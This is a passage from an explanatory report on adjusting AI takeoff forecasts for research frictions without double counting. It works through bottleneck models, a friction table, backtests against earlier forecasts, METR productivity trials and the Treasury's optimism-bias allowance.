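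Analysts should not add these lead times together. A company that needs a new chip factory, a power plant and a very large data centre can have all three built at the same time, so its total wait is the four to five years the factory takes. Adding the three lead times would give eight to eleven years.

Investor caution also overlaps with lead times. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps, waiting for evidence of returns before paying for the next one. Longer lead times slow growth by delaying that evidence, so separate deductions for cautious investors and slow construction could count the same wait twice. *GATE* makes hurried building expensive but does not explicitly model these waits. Epoch AI describes the resulting recommendation to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately as dubious.

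Forecasts should also start the slowdown later for training compute than for total compute. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by moving chips from other uses.

### Regulation in response to rapid change

Rapid construction can provoke opposition that did not exist when the industry was small. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that, by Senator Roger Marshall's own count, "several dozen counties" in Kansas had imposed moratoriums on data centres. Marshall supported these decisions, citing the centres' use of electricity and water and the few permanent jobs they provide.

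Forecasters can model this kind of friction by linking it to its trigger. Local moratoriums respond to construction, so they slow hardware growth but would do little to stop a software explosion in existing data centres. A national law passed after an AI system showed a dangerous ability could slow software research too, but only from that point on. Reducing r from the start of the forecast would represent neither case well.

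### What automation and markets could remove

Automation may also remove frictions that θ contains, such as the time new employees take to become fully productive. If a company's staff grows at 0.85 a year and nobody leaves, 35% of the staff joined in the last six months. If employees are half as productive as their colleagues for their first six months, the company loses 17% of its research effort. AI systems that start with full knowledge of the project would eliminate this loss, which would speed up progress by 12% if λ is 0.6.

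*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists many other human and institutional delays in research. Recruitment is slow, new scientists need years of training, visas can take months or years, and journals struggle to find reviewers. Automated researchers would not need visas or years of training, but they would still need ethical approval for studies of people and animals, biosafety approval for work on pathogens, and legal agreements to share data. Those delays matter a great deal in biology but are rare in AI software research. An analyst who applies a discount from medicine to software would therefore subtract for frictions that software researchers seldom face.

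Trammell points to gains that a ceiling on the number of useful researchers would not prevent. AI systems could develop better research judgement much faster than people do, and presumably would not leave a company to start a competitor. Developers may also eventually be able to make a group of AI systems more varied in their thinking than a human team.

Markets also adapt if they have time. In the earlier example, a 1% rise in price led to 0.5% more chips. If the same rise leads to 2% more chips after manufacturers have spent several years building factories, doubling the industry's spending eventually raises the number of chips by 59% instead of 26%. Some projects also finish much faster than usual. xAI completed Colossus in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI gives one to two years as typical for a data centre.

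Epoch AI suggests that companies could apply for permits before they have funding and that robots might speed up construction, but it still expects lead times to slow the growth of compute. Adaptations like these could remove much of the friction in a ten-year takeoff, but few would come soon enough to affect a ten-month one. The size of the discount therefore depends partly on how fast a takeoff the analyst is forecasting.

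### Setting a discount without data

When no data exist for a friction, the analyst should model the constraint itself and apply it only from the point where it binds. For automated research, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three quantities that matter in any field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. (This is not the Jones who proposed the law of motion.)

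Tadepalli's model includes all three. L is human research labour, X is the amount of AI labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. As long as AI provides no more than a share α of all labour, a company can spread people and AI systems evenly across the tasks, and the human tasks hold nothing back. With more AI labour than that, human tasks become a bottleneck. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed

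L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 in this model. The table uses illustrative values of 0.9 for α and 0.5 for σ.

| AI labour, relative to human labour | Capacity without the bottleneck | Capacity with the bottleneck | Correct discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 90 | 91 | 53 | 42% |
| 900 | 901 | 92 | 90% |

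Data from years when AI did less than nine times as much work as people would show no sign of this bottleneck. A constant discount of 42% would be much too large in the first two rows and much too small in the last. Once AI can do every task, the ceiling disappears and no discount is needed.

Analysts often do not know where a constraint starts to bind. If research input has been the scarcer factor, today's research effort is still useful, so the record puts Trammell's ceiling at or above today's level. Suppose an analyst thinks the ceiling lies between 1 and 10,000 times today's effort, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The median ceiling is then 100 times today's effort, and with a λ of 0.6, a 900-fold jump in labour speeds up progress 16-fold instead of 59-fold. There is also about a one in four chance that the ceiling is above 900 times today's effort, in which case it would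 not reduce the speedup.

For physical constraints, engineering calculations can replace historical data. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recommends choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and estimating the time or resources they would need to develop it. Such calculations have sometimes worked well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose only successful examples.

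The same approach can show when a constraint will stop limiting growth. Epoch AI cites a design by Damon Binder for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double in size in weeks. If that is right, a forecaster should include today's multi-year waits for power plants only until such robots become abundant.

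## Testing a discount and reporting the corrected forecast

Most forecasts involve several frictions at once, some old, some new and some about to disappear. The worked example below is invented, and the calculations in this section are original unless the text credits a source.

### A worked example

A modeller calibrates a takeoff model to a laboratory's recent record, and the model predicts that software progress will become eight times faster once AI systems take over the research. An analyst points out that the model has no term for experiment queues, code review, hiring delays or the wait for a grid connection, and estimates the percentage by which each slows the laboratory's progress. Because these percentages refer to pace rather than research effort, the corrections can be made without the exponent λ.

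| Friction | Pace lost in the estimation window | Pace lost in the forecast period | Gross factor | Factor for the change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment queues | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 = 1.00 |
| Review | 10% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83 |
| Hiring delays | 15% | None | 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.85 = 1.18 |
| Grid connection | None | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 / 1.00 = 0.70 |
| All four multiplied | | | 0.36 | 0.69 |
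| Resulting speed-up | | | 2.9 | 5.5 |

Multiplying the gross factors cuts the eightfold speed-up to 2.9. Counting only the changes, as the incremental friction rule requires, gives 5.5.

The lower figure contains two mistakes. Queues, review and hiring had already slowed the laboratory during the estimation window, so deducting for them again makes the result too low by a factor of 1.6. The gross column also keeps the 15% for hiring, although the laboratory will no longer need to recruit researchers. This lowers the result by another factor of 1.2.

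### Varying the past shares

The past shares are usually the least certain numbers in such a table. The next one varies them while holding the forecast-period losses fixed.

| Past share varied | Range | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment queues | 10% to 30% | 4.9 to 6.3 |
| Review | 5% to 15% | 5.2 to 5.8 |
| Hiring delays | 5% to 25% | 4.9 to 6.2 |
| All three together | As above | 4.1 to 7.5 |

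The whole range lies above 2.9. Even if the laboratory had lost nothing to any friction in the past, the speed-up would be 3.4, so no estimate of the past shares can justify the gross calculation.

If the analyst is confident that queues will not change, the queue factor is 1 regardless of how long queues were in the past, and the combined range narrows to 4.7–6.6.

How the percentages combine matters more. Multiplying is correct only if each friction removes a share of the pace the others leave. If each percentage is instead a share of the ideal pace, the losses add up. In that case, the laboratory kept 55% of its ideal pace in the past and will keep 25% in future, which gives a factor of 0.45 and a speed-up of 3.6. Applying the gross losses, which add up to 90%, would turn an eightfold speed-up into a 20% slowdown.

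### Applying the discount to past years

The easiest test is to run the discounted model on past years. In the example, the calibrated model reproduces the laboratory's record. If the analyst deducts the past losses for queues, review and hiring, the model starts the period at 61% of the pace the laboratory achieved. The shortfall shows that the parameters already included those losses.

The test works only if the analyst applies each friction at the strength it had in the past. Deducting 30% for grid connections from years when the laboratory never waited for one would also produce a shortfall, even though the parameters don't include that friction. The analyst can't tell from the model's fit whether a friction was present in those years, so they need separate evidence that it was.

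A calibrated model fits the years it was calibrated on almost automatically. A harder test is to calibrate it on the earlier years and predict the later ones, or to check a forecast that somebody published in advance.

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, made many numerical predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts actual progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A reader might conclude that the forecast had left out a friction of 35%, but the separate predictions don't support this:

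- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rose only about a fifth as much as predicted by mid-2025.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Compute grew mostly on schedule.
- The estimated boost from AI to software research fell behind mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate for early 2025. That is a corrected measurement, not a delay.
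- The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace according to a central run of the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times according to the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on how the forecasters average. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%.

AI Futures Project then makes a second adjustment for slower growth in training compute and staff. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The second adjustment moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Compute grew mostly on schedule in 2025, so the 65% reflects little of that later slowdown, and the second adjustment is mostly legitimate. The possible exception is the size of the largest training run, which AI Futures Project believes had not grown substantially since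 February 2025. If that had already held back the 2025 results, part of the second adjustment counts it again.

A more recent forecast missed in the other direction. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting reasoning models released between September 2024 and June 2026, and the line rises 14 points a year. It implies a score of about 168 for early November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, about five months ahead of the line.

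If an analyst had cut the slope by 20% from June onwards to allow for frictions, the forecast would have been 1.2 points lower and the miss slightly larger. This is weak evidence against the discount, because 1.2 points is small compared with the width of the interval. The gap between the discounted and undiscounted forecasts grows by 2.8 points a year, so they would take more than a year to separate clearly.

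We also can't tell from the high score which friction, if any, became milder. Better data, more compute, AI help with research or chance could each explain it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention AI contributions to research as a possible cause of faster progress, but call the score just one data point. The scale also shifts between publications. They put the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, at 169, but Lee had put it at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

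The choice of window matters far more here than a 20% discount. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and extending that trend would have given about 146 for November 2026. An analyst who knew only the older trend would have missed by 28 points even without a friction discount.

### Removing and restoring one friction at a time

In the worked example, the corrected speed-up is 5.5. Removing the queue correction does not change it, so queues play no part in the adjustment. Removing the review correction raises it to 6.6, removing the hiring correction lowers it to 4.7, and removing the grid correction raises it to 7.8. If the forecast holds compute fixed, 7.8 is the right figure, because a laboratory that builds no new data centres does not wait for new grid connections.

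The example multiplies its factors, so removing a friction always has the same proportional effect. A model that simulates the laboratory's work can reveal overlaps between frictions. Suppose researchers need 10 days to prepare and analyse an experiment. Between the two stages, they wait 4 days for a free machine while colleagues take 5 days to review the design, so the whole cycle lasts 15 days.

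| Friction | Days saved by removing it from the full cycle | Days added by restoring it to a cycle without either |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0 | 4 |
| Review | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

If the two waits were separate, the two columns would match in every row. An analyst who ran only the first test would think neither friction mattered much, while one who ran only the second would add 4 and 5 and predict a 19-day cycle. Running the test in both directions shows the overlap, and the last row gives the combined effect to use.

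The test measures how much each adjustment contributes to a forecast, so it is most useful for deciding which past shares are worth measuring. It cannot show whether a friction was already in the historical data.

### Measuring the net effect directly

To avoid estimating each friction separately, an analyst can measure how much faster people finish real work with AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried this several times.

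Earlier trials mostly used assigned tasks. Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task and estimated that AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They warned that the result might not apply to other work or tools.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a field trial with sixteen developers. The developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had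 cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards. A forecaster who only needs the net effect doesn't have to divide the 19% among them. The gap between the believed and measured effects is also a reason to be cautious about friction tables like the one above, since their percentages are usually guesses.

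The result is now old, and METR had trouble updating it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

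Becker and colleagues regard these figures as very weak evidence and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

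Self-reported effects are much larger. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median reported gain was 1.4-fold to 2-fold in the value of respondents' work, depending on the question, and 3-fold in speed. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains.

METR's newest design avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up is relative to the older model, so it does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. The hours also include only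 active human work, so a forecast in calendar time would still need to add any wait for training runs.

### Which discounts a measurement makes redundant

A field measurement already includes every friction that affected the work it timed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers recorded how long each task took, so the result includes time spent writing prompts, checking the AI's code and repairing it. An analyst who starts from this trial should not deduct anything more for unreliable AI output. The measurement may not include delays for other people.

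Code review is the clearest case. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports a similar pattern among 22,000 developers, with review time and bugs growing several times faster than individual gains.

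Suppose coding and review each take half the time needed to release a feature. AI makes coding three times as fast, but review takes 25% longer. The firm then releases features 1.26 times as fast. An analyst who measures this 1.26 and then subtracts 25% for slow review counts the slowdown twice and gets 0.95, a loss instead of a gain. An analyst who measured only the threefold gain in coding would be right to adjust for review.

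| What was measured | Further discounts it makes redundant | Frictions it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Writing prompts, checking and repairing AI output | Review by colleagues |
| Software a firm releases | The same, plus review | Shortage of compute for research |
| Research progress at an AI company | The same, plus queues for experiments | Frictions that appear only at a larger scale |

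Figures for the amount of code are an even less direct measure of the net effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure and assuming code of equal quality, the economic models of METR researcher Kwa (2026) imply that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. Converting the eightfold increase in code into this smaller productivity gain does not double count frictions, because coding is only part of research and a count of merged code leaves out the rest.

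The bottom row of the table matters most for takeoff models. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Outsiders therefore cannot yet use the assessment to replace separate estimates of each friction.

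Even a perfect measurement would describe only today's AI systems in today's organisations, so it would still need the range test before anyone applied it to a workforce hundreds of times larger.

### The Treasury's allowance for optimism

Governments face a similar problem when they budget for large projects. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guide to appraising spending, requires officials to adjust explicitly for optimism bias, the tendency of appraisals to be too hopeful about costs, benefits and timetables. Under the *Green Book supplementary guidance*, officials should base this general allowance on data from past or similar projects, so it reflects the ordinary troubles of such projects without listing them.

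The allowance shrinks as officials deal with specific risks. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an unusual civil engineering project with a basic cost of £100 million and an allowance of 66%, or £66 million. Officials then identify a risk that would add £30 million and spend £10 million on a measure that fully prevents it. The basic cost rises to £110 million and the allowance falls to £36 million, so the total falls from £166 million to £146 million. Keeping the full £66 million allowance would still budget £30 million for a risk that the measure had already removed.

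Officials may reduce the allowance only for risks they have prevented. An article on an LSE blog argues that planners of the British railway HS2 broke this rule by reducing the allowance for risks they had only planned to mitigate, which made the estimate optimistic again. A takeoff forecaster would make the same mistake by dropping a discount for slow review because a developer intends to automate review.

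The guidance is less helpful for a risk that officials have priced but not prevented. It defines the contingency budget as the remaining allowance plus the value of any remaining risk. If nobody prevents the risk, a literal reading gives £66 million + £30 million = £96 million. But if the 66% came from projects that suffered similar setbacks, the £66 million already includes the £30 million. In that case, a forecaster should subtract the £30 million from the allowance and list it separately, which keeps the total at £66 million.

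The same step works for a takeoff forecast. Suppose a forecaster multiplies every predicted speed-up by 0.60 because earlier forecasts of this kind were too high by that much, then models slower review separately with a factor of 0.83. If slower review was one of the reasons for the earlier misses, the general factor should rise to 0.72, so that the two factors still multiply to 0.60. Grid connections played no part in those misses, so their factor of 0.70 lowers the total to 0.42.

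### What to report

A sufficient report on the adjustments in the worked example would fit into a short table. The dates are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimation window | 2016–2025 for the exponents, 2025 alone for the pace of progress |
| Frictions inside the calibration | Queues 20%, review 10%, hiring delays 15%, all as shares of pace in 2025 |
| Frictions added or removed | Slower review × 0.83, grid connection × 0.70, no more hiring delays × 1.18 |
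| Overlaps | Review may run during queues; the factors assume that it does not |
| Speed-up without any adjustment | 8.0 |
| Speed-up with the adjustments | 5.5, or 4.1 to 7.5 across the plausible past shares |

Forecasters most often leave out the second row. Without it, a reader who sees "review × 0.83" cannot tell whether the forecaster expects review to slow the pace by 17% in total or by a further 17% beyond its past effect. The entry should also label each share as a measurement or a guess.

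The Green Book also calls for switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before the decision changed. Suppose a government would act differently if the speed-up were below 4. With the other factors unchanged, grid delays would have to reduce the pace by 49%, instead of 30%, to bring the speed-up down to 4. Officials can ask an electricity company whether delays could have that large an effect, since it is likely to know far more about grid connections than about takeoff models.
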